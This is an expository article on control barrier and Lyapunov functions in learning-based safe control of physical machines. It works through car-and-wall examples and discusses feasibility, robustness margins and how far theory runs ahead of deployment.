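# The gap between theory and practice in learning-based safe control with barrier and Lyapunov functions

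## What barrier and Lyapunov functions do, and where learning enters

Engineers use a barrier function to prove that a controlled machine stays within safe limits. They use a Lyapunov function to prove that the machine settles at a target, for example that a drone returns to its hovering point after a gust. Both functions come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes by feedback. They matter most for safety-critical systems such as cars, aircraft and power grids, whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Since the late 2010s, researchers have combined these functions with machine learning, hoping to get both the performance of a trained controller and the assurance of a proof.

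### States, inputs and safe sets

Control theory describes a machine at an instant by a list of numbers called its state, written x. For a car on a straight road two numbers will do, position and speed. The control input u is the command to the machine, here the acceleration. Most work on barrier functions assumes that the state changes according to a control-affine model:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

The left side, x′, is the rate at which the state changes. The drift term, f(x), describes how the state changes when the input is zero, as when a car coasts. The term g(x) determines how strongly the input u acts. The input is only multiplied by g(x), never squared or put inside a sine, and this restriction later makes the safety calculation easy. Real machines also have limits, such as a brake's maximum force, so u must come from a set U of permitted inputs.

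*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) expresses safety through a function h of the state. The safe set contains every state x with h(x) ≥ 0 (some authors reverse the sign), and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. In this literature, a system is safe when its safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. This definition covers all future time, not just the duration of a test. An earlier version of the idea comes from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced safety as a property of programs in 1977. There, safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and its counterpart, liveness, means that something good eventually happens, such as a system settling at a target.

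### Lyapunov functions

A function V is a Lyapunov function for a target state if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory of the controlled system. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalized energy. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. An inequality that holds at each state is enough to prove stability, so there is no need to solve the equations of motion or follow infinitely many trajectories. A function that proves stability or safety in this way is called a certificate.

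A control Lyapunov function (CLF) extends the idea to a machine whose controller is still to be chosen. At every state x there must be some u in U with

∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −cV(x)

The gradient ∇V(x) lists how fast V changes with each number in the state, so the product on the left is the rate at which V changes over time. The positive constant c sets how fast V must shrink.

A Lyapunov function V could also be used for safety. Because V never increases as the system evolves, every region V(x) ≤ k is forward invariant. But this also means that a car with a parking space as its target could not back out of the space, even in an empty car park. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since it confines the system to ever smaller regions around the target, while safety only requires it to stay inside the largest one.

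### The stopping-distance problem

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is only 6 metres from the wall at that speed, it will crash whatever the driver or the software does. "Not yet touching the wall" is therefore not a safe set, because no controller can make it forward invariant. "Distance at least v²/(2a)" is a safe set, because a car that meets this condition can keep meeting it by braking fully until it stops.

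*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) derives the same bound for any speed and any acceleration limit. It also shows that the naive set is inadequate, since an object at the wall counts as safe even when it is moving into the wall at the speed of light.

The same problem arises in other systems. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car doesn't leave the road immediately, but it may already be unable to avoid doing so. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a mobile robot's speed, its orientation and the motion of nearby obstacles can each make a collision unavoidable while there is still open space between the robot and the obstacle.

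Kim used a simulation to measure the effect of ignoring this. A disc-shaped robot with inertia and an acceleration limit of 5 m/s² crossed a 10-metre square containing ten round obstacles. Its controller's only hard rule was that the robot must not overlap an obstacle two time steps (a fiftieth of a second) ahead. The robot collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on its top speed. When the robot was modelled without inertia, so that it could stop instantly, the corresponding rule produced no collisions.

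### The control barrier function condition

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h for which, at every state x of the safe set, some u in U satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes over time under the input u. On the right, α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with its argument; engineers often use α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h is large and the right side is strongly negative, so h may fall quickly. Near the boundary, h is small and may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it cannot fall. Wabersich and colleagues call this a "braking" effect.

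For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the maximum deceleration, and take h = d − v²/(2a). Then h changes at the rate −v − (v/a)u, where a negative u means braking. Full braking, u = −a, makes this rate zero. Since −α(h) is at most zero when h ≥ 0, full braking always keeps the rate at or above −α(h), so h is a CBF.

The obvious alternative, h = d, does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain u. The brakes affect distance only through speed. At the wall the condition would be −v ≥ 0, which is false for any approaching car. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by differentiating h again until the input appears, which produces exponential or high-order CBFs. The design must still account for the input limits.

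Kim therefore separates a candidate CBF from a valid one. A candidate is any smooth function that someone proposes, usually from geometry, whose safe set contains no forbidden state. It becomes valid only once somebody has shown that the condition holds throughout that set under the machine's real input limits. His simulations show why the distinction matters. With a high-order CBF in place of the naive rule and cautious settings of α (gains of 1 or 2), the robot never collided. With the same robot and obstacles but gains of 5, it collided in up to 82 per cent of trials. As Kim notes, the collision-free runs do not prove that the cautious settings are valid.

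According to the central theorem in Ames and colleagues, if h is a valid CBF and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks inputs satisfying the inequality keeps the system in the set. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change of state never causes a jump in the command. If the inequality also holds outside the set, a system that noise has pushed out drifts back, because h is negative there, which makes the right side positive and forces h to rise.

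One way to construct a valid h starts from a backup controller, a fixed manoeuvre that designers trust, such as braking hard. The value of h at each state is the smallest clearance that occurs when the manoeuvre is followed from that state to its end. For the car, full braking from distance d takes v²/(2a) metres and leaves d − v²/(2a), which is the function above. The method is exact when a formula for the manoeuvre exists. Otherwise a computer must simulate the manoeuvre and estimate gradients numerically, which Ames and colleagues warn becomes demanding as the number of state variables grows.

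### The safety filter

A CBF does not drive the car. It usually sits in a safety filter, a module between the machine and its nominal controller, the controller that pursues the task. The nominal controller may be a hand-written program, a neural network or a person. The most common design, the CBF-QP, repeats a short cycle many times a second:

1. Measure or estimate the state x.
2. Read the command u_nom from the nominal controller.
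3. Compute h(x), its gradient, and from them the inequality that a safe input must satisfy.
4. Find the permitted input closest to u_nom that satisfies the inequality, by minimizing ‖u − u_nom‖².
5. Send that input to the machine.

Step 4 is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance subject to constraints that are linear in u. The control-affine model makes the constraints linear. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly and reliably. If u_nom already satisfies the constraints, the filter returns it unchanged.

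For the car, the inequality becomes u ≤ −a + aγh/v. The table applies it to five separate snapshots, with a = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second. In each, the car is moving at 10 m/s and the nominal controller commands an acceleration of +1 m/s².

| Distance to wall | h | Largest safe input | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
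| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 9 m | −1 m | −5.5 m/s² | none exists |

The last row shows a loss of feasibility. Satisfying the inequality would require more braking than the car can produce, so the quadratic program has no solution and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. With a valid CBF and a perfect model, a car that starts in a safe state never reaches such a state.

A larger γ lets the car brake later, while a smaller one slows it early, perhaps unnecessarily. The choice of h can also make the safe set smaller than it needs to be. For a pendulum balanced upright with a weak motor, Wabersich and colleagues permit an angle of 0.3 radians either way, but the safe set of their hand-built CBF reaches only about 0.16. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a numerical method, recovers a larger set by computing on a grid which states still allow the controller to keep the pendulum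 within its limits. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The same quadratic program can include a Lyapunov condition as well as the barrier condition, so that the machine makes progress toward its goal while staying safe. The two conditions may conflict, as when an obstacle stands in front of the goal. Designers then allow violations of the Lyapunov condition, at a penalty, but strictly enforce the barrier condition. The machine may stop safely short of the goal and remain there, which Dawson and colleagues call deadlock.

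### From Lyapunov to neural certificates

Aleksandr Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo proved the corresponding result for safety, that a safe set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point on the set's boundary. Others later rediscovered this theorem, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. In the 2000s, researchers introduced barrier certificates, whose conditions are close to Nagumo's, to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

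The first barrier functions for systems with inputs required that, at every point in the set, some input keep h from decreasing. A car under that rule could never reduce its safety margin. The modern CBF of the 2010s relaxed the rule by letting h decrease, as long as its rate of change stays at or above −α(h(x)). For control-affine systems, this condition can be written as a constraint in a quadratic program, which turned a proof technique into something engineers can add to an existing controller.

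Researchers proposed using neural networks as Lyapunov functions long before practical work took off in about 2018. According to Dawson and colleagues, Prokhorov proposed a neural Lyapunov function in 1994 and Serpen framed the search for one as an optimization problem in 2005, both without a demonstration. In 2008, Noroozi and colleagues got the approach to work on systems with two or three state variables. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to identify the states from which a simulated pendulum returns to its target. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together, using a solver to search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions.

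Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error from a numerical reward, has its own history of using these functions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) traces that history to work by Perkins and Barto in 2002. In that work, the program learned only when to switch between controllers that engineers had designed with Lyapunov functions, so that any switching pattern it learned was safe.

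### Four places for learning

"Learning-based safe control" covers arrangements that can fail in very different ways. This section distinguishes four of them by which part is learned, and therefore which part people have to trust.

In one arrangement, learning produces the nominal controller and engineers design the filter by hand. The controller may be arbitrarily bad, since the filter corrects it. Safety therefore depends on the filter's function h, the model f and g, the input limits and the measurement of the state. The filter can also help during training. Kushwaha and Biron report that on pendulum and car-following tasks, filtered learners needed 30 to 60 per cent fewer samples to reach a given level of safety. However, the machine executes the filtered action rather than the one the learner proposed, which can bias what the learner learns. A successful trial of this arrangement tests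 the hand-designed filter and gives little evidence about whether learned components can support a safety guarantee.

Learning can also supply the model, or a correction to it. Wabersich and colleagues distinguish the designer's model, f, from f_true, the way the machine actually moves, and note that even cars of the same type differ because of manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts. If the stopping car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, and a filter that waits until the car is 10 metres from the wall lets it hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Measurements of states and inputs can shrink such errors, but people must still trust a bound on the error that remains, including in conditions the data did not cover. Some methods, such as Gaussian processes, attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction for this purpose. Others build physics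 into the model, because a model fitted to data alone may predict unstable or physically impossible motion (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*). Even networks that obey the physical laws governing energy can fail to reproduce a stable resting point.

The most ambitious use of learning is to learn the certificate itself. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main difficulty is finding a valid CBF under bounded inputs, since using one is easy. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) states that no general construction exists for nonlinear systems. Researchers therefore represent h or V with a neural network and train it to satisfy the conditions.

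Dawson and colleagues give the example of a satellite that must stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from another. They sample 100,000 states and penalize the network for three faults: marking a safe state as unsafe, marking an unsafe state as safe, and leaving the quadratic program without a solution unless it relaxes the barrier condition. Training reduces the average penalty over the samples, but the theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every state, including those between the samples. Here, that has to be taken on trust unless a computer-checked proof establishes it.

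In Derajić's design, the network learns only a non-negative correction, which the program subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The car's v²/(2a) is one such correction. The resulting safe set excludes every obstacle the robot has represented, however wrong the network is. But if the correction is too small, the set can still include states from which the robot cannot stop in time, so Derajić calls these functions barrier candidates. He has tried them on ground and aerial robots.

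Finally, a certificate can enter the training reward and then disappear. In the Lyapunov form that Kushwaha and Biron describe, the learner receives the ordinary reward r plus a bonus:

r + λ(γ_R Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), with Φ = −V

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, γ_R is the discount that reinforcement learning applies to future rewards, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Actions that lower V receive more reward. Related methods put the certificate into the training loss or into the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Nothing checks the controller's commands after training, so the user has to trust the whole trained controller.

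Kim tested a barrier version of this on a simulated robot moving through a crowd of 20 obstacles, with 500 episodes for each condition. Adding the barrier term to the reward cut collisions from 19.4 to 15.6 per cent. Adding a CBF-QP to the original controller cut them to 10.8 per cent, and using both cut them to 9.8 per cent. Kim calls the reward-trained controller "safety-informed", which seems apt because the reward term reduces collisions but does not guarantee safety. The filtered controllers still had collisions. With many obstacles at once, the constraints can become incompatible, and a filter that acts ten times a second only approximates the continuous-time control that the safety theorem assumes.

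### The claim under examination

A common complaint is that the theory of these methods is ahead of their demonstration on safety-critical systems. Kushwaha and Biron reviewed two decades of work in reinforcement learning and conclude that a gap between theory and deployment remains. The causes they list include real-world validation, feasibility, partial observability and the behaviour of certificates under distribution shift (a difference between training conditions and conditions of use). Wabersich and colleagues see a related obstacle in missing safety certificates, which often keep innovative designs in research settings.

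The complaint is less obviously true of hand-designed filters, which have already run on a semi-trailer truck and on a racing drone at 100 km/h. Whether it holds for learned safety components is a separate question, and a trial that answers one may leave the other untouched. The evidence on both comes in several kinds, here in rough order of their distance from everyday use:

- Theorems establish what follows if their assumptions hold.
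- Computer-checked proofs establish that one particular learned function meets its conditions for one particular model.
- Simulations cover thousands of situations cheaply, with physics that the experimenter has chosen.
- Laboratory robots bring in real friction, delay and sensor noise, mostly where a failure costs little.
- Trials on roads and test tracks involve vehicles heavy and fast enough to kill.
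- Flight trials on full-size aircraft add a machine that cannot simply stop.
- Approval standards lay down what a developer must show before the public may be exposed to the risk.

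## What the safety theorems assume

The main theorem on control barrier functions is conditional: if certain things hold, the machine never leaves its safe set. The theorem itself is not in doubt. Even Kim, who criticizes much of its use, calls it correct. Doubts about a safety claim therefore concern the conditions. Here is the theorem with all of them written out. Suppose that:

1. h is a valid CBF, so that at every state of the safe set some input within the machine's real limits satisfies the barrier condition, and the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary;
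2. the controller always chooses such an input, and its command is a locally Lipschitz function of the state;
3. f and g describe how the machine actually moves;
4. the controller knows the state x exactly;
5. the controller updates its command continuously.

Then a machine that starts in the safe set stays there for all time.

Ames and colleagues state the first two conditions as hypotheses. The other three rarely appear in a theorem because the notation already implies them. Using x′ = f(x) + g(x)k(x) to describe a machine under the controller k means assuming that the model matches the machine exactly, that k receives the true state, and that the command can change at every instant.

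### What breaks the conditions on a real machine

Keeping a machine in a set that looks safe may take a stronger command than the machine can carry out. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives two examples. In the first, a state follows x′ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and the designer wants x to stay at or below 2. At x = 2, even the strongest opposing input, u = −1, leaves x growing at a rate of 1, so x passes the limit. The second is the driving rule of staying at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. If a car can brake at only a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.45 m/s², full braking shrinks the required gap by 1.8 × 2.45 = 4.4 metres each second (ignoring air resistance). A driver who is at the minimum gap and closing in faster than 4.4 m/s will break the rule.

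The Lipschitz condition rules out commands that jump, because an equation of motion with jumps may have no solution or several. A quadratic program can produce jumps when a different constraint becomes the limiting one, or when the solver stops at its numerical tolerance. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, show that better software cannot always remove the jumps. They construct a system with a bounded safe set in which every state has a safe input, with a margin on the boundary, but no continuous controller is safe. The safe inputs form two disconnected regions, neither of which extends across the whole set, so any safe controller has to jump from one to the other. Their system is not control-affine. For control-affine systems with a bounded safe set, they cite a result that the smallest safe command is locally Lipschitz if the inequality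 holds with a margin on the boundary.

One source of model error is the difference between the commanded input and the input that reaches the machine. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) list actuator dynamics, delay, rounding, saturation and noise as the usual causes. On their automated truck, commanded and actual acceleration differed by up to about 4 m/s² during hard braking, which is close to the braking capacity of the car in the wall example.

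The theorems also assume that the controller knows the true state, but in practice it has only an estimate, which software reconstructs from noisy, late and partial measurements. In *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) points out that the proof no longer applies to the machine once the filter evaluates h at the estimate. A car that reads its distance to the wall as 10.5 metres when it is 10 will start braking half a metre too late.

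Finally, computers update commands in steps. A filter that runs ten times a second holds each command for a tenth of a second, during which a car at 10 m/s travels a metre. The inequality held when the filter computed the command, but the theorem does not guarantee that it still holds at the end of that metre.

### Guarantees that assume their own conclusion

Kim's complaint is about the first two conditions. He illustrates it with a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps the system in the set C whenever it starts there, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof is immediate, but the theorem doesn't help an engineer, because the whole problem was to find that controller.

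According to Kim, published guarantees often have the same structure in less obvious form. In the typical argument he describes, researchers state the CBF theorem for a general control-affine system, propose a function from geometry (usually the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of its radius), put it into a quadratic program, and conclude that the system is safe. Calling the function a CBF assumes that the program has a solution at every state of the set under the machine's real limits. Nobody has shown this, so the function is still a candidate and the theorem does not yet apply.

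The reasoning is more circular than Kim describes. Ames and colleagues prove a converse result that if a safe set is bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller can keep the system inside, then h is a CBF on that set. For bounded sets, assuming that h is a CBF is therefore almost the same as assuming that a safe controller exists. The safety theorem is still useful because it replaces a question about infinitely many trajectories with an inequality that can be checked state by state, but someone has to check it. Kim doesn't count the papers that omit this check, so his essay is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

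Kim adds that experiments often fail to expose the omission because the system would be safe anyway. He calls a system passively safe with respect to a set if it stays in the set under zero input. If zero is a permitted command, sending it forever keeps the set forward invariant, and no barrier function is needed. The main examples are models without drift, in which f(x) = 0. A small wheeled robot that takes velocity commands stops when the command is zero, and so does a robot arm whose fast inner controller tracks commanded joint speeds. In Kim's simulations of both, a naive rule that the robot must not overlap an obstacle worked as well as a CBF.

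A velocity-controlled robot stops under zero input, whereas a car at speed keeps rolling and an aircraft keeps flying. A paper that proves a theorem for general systems and then demonstrates it on a velocity-controlled robot therefore tests it on a system where it is least needed. Moving obstacles bring back some of the difficulty, because a person walking towards a stationary robot lowers h. Safety then depends on how fast people may walk and how fast the robot can retreat.

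### How the gain uses up the brakes

The car and the wall show how much can turn on a single number. With d, v and u as before (distance, speed towards the wall and acceleration), take the obvious candidate, h = d, which needs a second-order barrier because u does not appear in its rate of change. Following the construction in Ames and colleagues, the designer adds a second function, p = αd − v, and requires p to satisfy a barrier condition with the same gain α:

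p′ = −u − αv ≥ −α(αd − v), which gives u ≤ α²d − 2αv

This second-order barrier is supposed to certify the set of states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ αd. On the edge where v = αd, the inequality reduces to u ≤ −αv, so the car must brake at a rate of at least αv.

The table shows the result at 5 m/s for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The last two columns cover an easier case, in which the car approaches from far away and its nominal controller holds a steady 5 m/s.

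| Gain α | Distance at the edge of the set | Braking required at the edge | Distance at which the filter first acts | Peak braking required on approach from afar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 10 m/s² | 5 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 5 | 1 m | 25 m/s² | 2 m | 9.2 m/s² |

Only the gain of 1 gives a valid barrier at this speed. In general, the gain must not exceed the maximum deceleration divided by the top speed. With a gain of 5, the filter first acts 2 metres from the wall, but the car needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even under full braking.

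The problem with a gain of 2 is harder to detect. At 2.5 metres full braking would just stop the car, but the inequality requires twice the available braking, so the quadratic program has no solution. A car that approaches from afar never gets into this state, because the filter starts slowing it at 5 metres and never needs more than αv/e, or 3.7 m/s², of braking. Test runs that all start far from the wall would therefore pass, even though the set contains states for which the guarantee is false. A pedestrian who steps out 2.5 metres ahead puts the car in one of those states. This is one reason collision-free runs, such as Kim's at a gain of 2, can fail to prove that a barrier is valid.

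Lowering the gain can make the car too cautious. With a gain of 1, it begins to slow 10 metres out, four times its stopping distance, and in heavy traffic or a narrow corridor it may hardly move. The designer can instead restrict the safety claim to lower speeds, or choose a better h, such as the stopping-distance function d − v²/(2a). *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a learned model to adapt the gains during operation. This recovers some performance but makes safety depend on the learned model.

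### Constraints that conflict

Two constraints that are each feasible alone can be infeasible together. For example, the barrier for the wall may require the car to brake at 3 m/s² or more, while a barrier for the truck close behind requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or less. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses a form of Farkas' lemma, a result on linear inequalities, to give the exact condition for such conflicts. If inputs are unlimited and both constraints depend on the input, they can conflict only when they push the input in exactly opposite directions. This is rare for a drone that can accelerate in three dimensions but common for a machine with one input, such as a car that can only accelerate or brake, because its constraints can point in only two directions.

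Input limits are further constraints. In *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026) derive necessary and sufficient conditions, for a class of linear systems, under which the input and output limits can be satisfied together at every state in the operating set. Some barrier parameters fail these conditions, so their procedure searches for better ones and relaxes the input limit if it finds none. Relaxing the limit is reasonable if an engineer set it below the actuator's maximum to reduce wear, but impossible if it is the maximum itself.

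Tuning cannot always remove the conflict between the Lyapunov condition, which steers the system towards the target, and the barrier condition for an obstacle in the way. A Lyapunov function and a barrier function are strictly compatible if, at every state except the target, some input satisfies both inequalities with a margin. Mestres and Cortés show that no such pair exists if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in an open hall. In that example, robots that start to the left of the line behind the pillar should pass it on the left, and those that start to the right should pass it on the right. A continuous controller can't switch from one to the other without an in-between starting point from which the robot does neither.

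The usual remedy, relaxing the Lyapunov condition at a penalty, adds a number called slack. In the form that Ames and colleagues give, the program chooses this number, δ, along with the input, and requires

∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −γ(V(x)) + δ

where γ plays the same role for V as α does for h. The cost to be minimized includes a penalty pδ² (here p is a positive weight). The program then has a solution whenever the barrier condition has one. The price is the stability guarantee: while δ is positive, V may stop falling or even rise, and no theorem says that the machine will reach its target. A heavier penalty makes δ smaller but cannot make an impossible pair of constraints possible.

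Slack on the barrier condition has a worse effect. It ensures that the program always returns a command, which makes the software look robust, but the proof of safety fails at the states where the slack is in use. When two barriers conflict, as with the wall and the truck, slack only determines which collision the system risks.

### Building a set that the machine can hold

Two families of methods deal with input limits by constructing a smaller safe set. Agrawal and Panagou start from an h that fails and define a second function,

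b₁(x) = the smallest value, over all permitted u, of h′(x, u) + α₀(h(x))

where h′ is the rate of change of h. If b₁ ≥ 0 at a state on the boundary of the original set, then even the worst permitted input cannot push the machine out there. The designer now has to keep b₁ at or above zero, and can repeat the step to get b₂, b₃ and so on. The states where all these functions are non-negative form the inner safe set. If some permitted input always satisfies the barrier condition for the last function, that function is an input-constrained CBF and the inner set is forward invariant.

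In their small example, h = 2 − x and α₀(h) = kh. The new function is b₁ = −x − 1 + k(2 − x), which is non-negative when x ≤ (2k − 1)/(k + 1). For k = 1 the inner set is x ≤ 0.5, and the controller can keep the state inside it. For k = 2 it is x ≤ 1, the largest set in which any controller could keep the state, since beyond 1 the drift is stronger than the input. For k = 3 it is x ≤ 1.25, and the construction fails. The method therefore produces another candidate, which someone must check. In their cruise-control study, Agrawal and Panagou chose the number of repetitions and the functions α arbitrarily, and they used symbolic algebra software because the expressions grow long. They also assume a known model and a known state.

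A backup CBF uses a trusted manoeuvre to keep the system safe without needing a formula for h. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The designer supplies a backup controller, which performs the manoeuvre, and a small backup set that it can reach and stay in, such as standing still short of the wall. At each time step, the computer simulates the backup controller from the present state over a fixed horizon T. The state counts as safe if the simulated trajectory avoids every forbidden state and reaches the backup set by time T. The filter may then choose any command that keeps the state safe by this test, and at least one always exists because the backup command qualifies. If the model is correct, the filter is provably feasible under input limits, even when the original h is not a CBF.

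The method has several limitations. At every step, the filter must compute how the end of the trajectory would change if the present state changed slightly. For n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations, which is 6 for the car and 156 for an aircraft model with 12 variables. Van Wijk and colleagues note that certification rules may also exclude software that solves large quadratic programs on board. The program checks the trajectory only at discrete points. The safe set also depends on the backup manoeuvre. If braking is the only backup, the filter will treat a state as unsafe even if the car could have swerved to safety from it.

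A variant that needs less computation blends the nominal and backup commands, using more of the backup as the system approaches the boundary. It requires neither the gradients nor the quadratic program, and it always respects the input limits. But in a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, the blended command oscillated at the boundary, where the nominal controller pushed forward and the backup braked. Their own method uses a formula instead of a numerical solver to compute the smallest share of the backup command that satisfies the barrier conditions. In the same test, it gave smooth commands and matched the full method.

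Backup methods depend heavily on the model because they rely on a simulation of the next few seconds. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) therefore requires the simulated trajectory to keep an extra clearance, large enough to cover how far the real trajectory could stray from the simulated one. The proof assumes a known upper bound on the disturbance and a backup controller that can keep the system in the backup set under any disturbance within that bound. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reduces the clearance during operation as an estimator learns the disturbance, but it still starts from a bound supplied in advance.

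### Putting a bound in place of an assumption

The best-known reply to disturbances accepts that the machine may leave the safe set and limits how far. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines the idea: if the disturbance is never larger than δ, the machine stays in an enlarged set, and the enlargement shrinks to nothing as δ goes to zero. Alan and colleagues give a practical version for a machine that receives u + d when the command is u. They add a margin to the barrier condition. Write L for the size of ∇h(x)·g(x), which measures how strongly the input acts on h, and use the linear form α(h) = α_c h. The command must satisfy

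∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α_c h(x) + L²/ε

where the designer chooses the positive number ε. A disturbance of size δ can lower the rate of change of h by at most Lδ. Completing the square shows that L²/ε − Lδ is never less than −εδ²/4, whatever L is. It follows that h can never fall below −εδ²/(4α_c), provided the machine started in the safe set.

A small ε gives a tight guarantee but makes the controller conservative. For the truck, with δ = 4.5 m/s², α_c = 0.1 per second and ε = 0.8, the formula allows a violation of 40.5 metres, which is enough to permit a collision with the vehicle ahead. Even with that setting, the truck followed about 25 metres further back than its designers intended. Alan and colleagues call such guarantees "nearly meaningless". They let ε grow with h instead, so that the filter is strict near the boundary and relaxed far from it. This cut the worst violation allowed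 by the theorem to 4.4 metres and increased the following distance by 4.7 metres. The required gap at standstill was 2 metres, so the improved theorem still does not rule out a collision, although the truck performed better in trials than the theorem guaranteed.

The same theory applies to learned models. *Robust Safety-Critical Control* (Taylor, 2023) describes controllers that collect data in repeated runs, learn a correction to the model, and use it to update the CBF condition. The theory treats the error that remains after learning as the disturbance, and the guarantee weakens as that error grows.

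Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, learn h itself from recordings of safe driving. They assume error bounds on f, on g and on the map from camera image to state, each valid everywhere. They also assume that an image determines the state uniquely, which fails when a lorry blocks the view. Given these bounds, their proof of validity depends on how densely the recorded states fill the safe set and on how fast the learned function can change between them. Systems with more state variables need far more recorded states for the same density: a grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points for two variables and a million for six. They tested the method in a driving simulator.

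Measurement-robust CBFs deal with errors in the state estimate. If the true state lies within a distance ε_m of the estimate, the filter can bound how much each term of the inequality could change over that distance and subtract the worst case. In the version van Dolderen sets out, the margin is a + b‖u‖, where a and b are each ε_m times a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the terms of the inequality vary with the state. If the inequality holds at the estimate after this margin is subtracted, it also holds at the true state.

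The filter in effect enlarges every obstacle. If a car measures its speed as 10 m/s with an error of up to 0.5 m/s, the braking distance to allow for rises from 10 to 11 metres, plus any error in the distance measurement. This can close gaps that the robot would fit through. Van Dolderen uses smaller margins where the robot's perception is accurate to reduce this problem, and reports up to 68.5 per cent less conservatism than the standard method in simulation. Part of that gain comes from ignoring the steepest estimates of how the terms vary, but the worst-case guarantee holds only if the filter uses all of them.

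Taylor uses sampled-data CBFs to handle the delay between commands. They replace the continuous model with an approximate formula for the machine's state at the next step, and impose the barrier condition on that state. This gives what he calls practical safety, meaning that the machine may leave the safe set slightly, but by less as the steps get shorter. He demonstrated this in simulation. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* addresses the related problem of commands that take effect late. It evaluates the condition at the state predicted for when the command will take effect, and adds a margin for prediction errors.

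### Where the bounds come from

Input-constrained and backup CBFs can remove the assumption of feasibility once a valid function or backup manoeuvre exists for the model. Sampled-data methods nearly remove the assumption they address, because engineers choose the sampling rate and can measure it precisely. Methods that handle model error, disturbance and measurement error replace the assumption of zero error with an assumed bound, which someone must determine.

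Alan and colleagues found their bound by comparing commanded with actual acceleration in recordings of the truck. The largest difference was around 4 m/s², and they set the bound at 4.5 m/s². This is sensible engineering, but the measurements come from one truck without a trailer in one braking manoeuvre. A heavy load, worn brakes or ice would require new measurements. Bounding the error of a camera-based state estimate is harder, because the bound has to cover every image the camera might record.

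The theorems also differ in what they guarantee when the disturbance or error is larger than expected. Input-to-state safety holds for every value of δ, so its guarantee still applies but is weaker. With constant ε, a disturbance twice as large as expected makes the worst violation four times as large. Measurement-robust CBFs and disturbance-robust backup CBFs fix the bound in advance, and their theorems no longer apply if the error exceeds it.

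These remedies also draw on the same limited braking capacity. Alan and colleagues define their robust barrier for unlimited inputs, as does the measurement-robust theory that van Dolderen builds on. In the wall example with α = 1, the edge of the set at 5 m/s already requires all of the available 5 m/s². Applying the input-to-state margin to p, with ε = 1, raises the requirement to 6 m/s², so the barrier is no longer valid. The designer has to lower the certified top speed to 4 m/s, and a margin for measurement error would lower it further.

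*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) shows how assumptions can accumulate when a method tries to handle both learning and input limits. The method learns a physical system's energy function with a statistical error bound, then needs four more assumptions to show that the barrier condition is feasible under bounded inputs. One of them sets a minimum on how strongly the inputs must act on the barrier.

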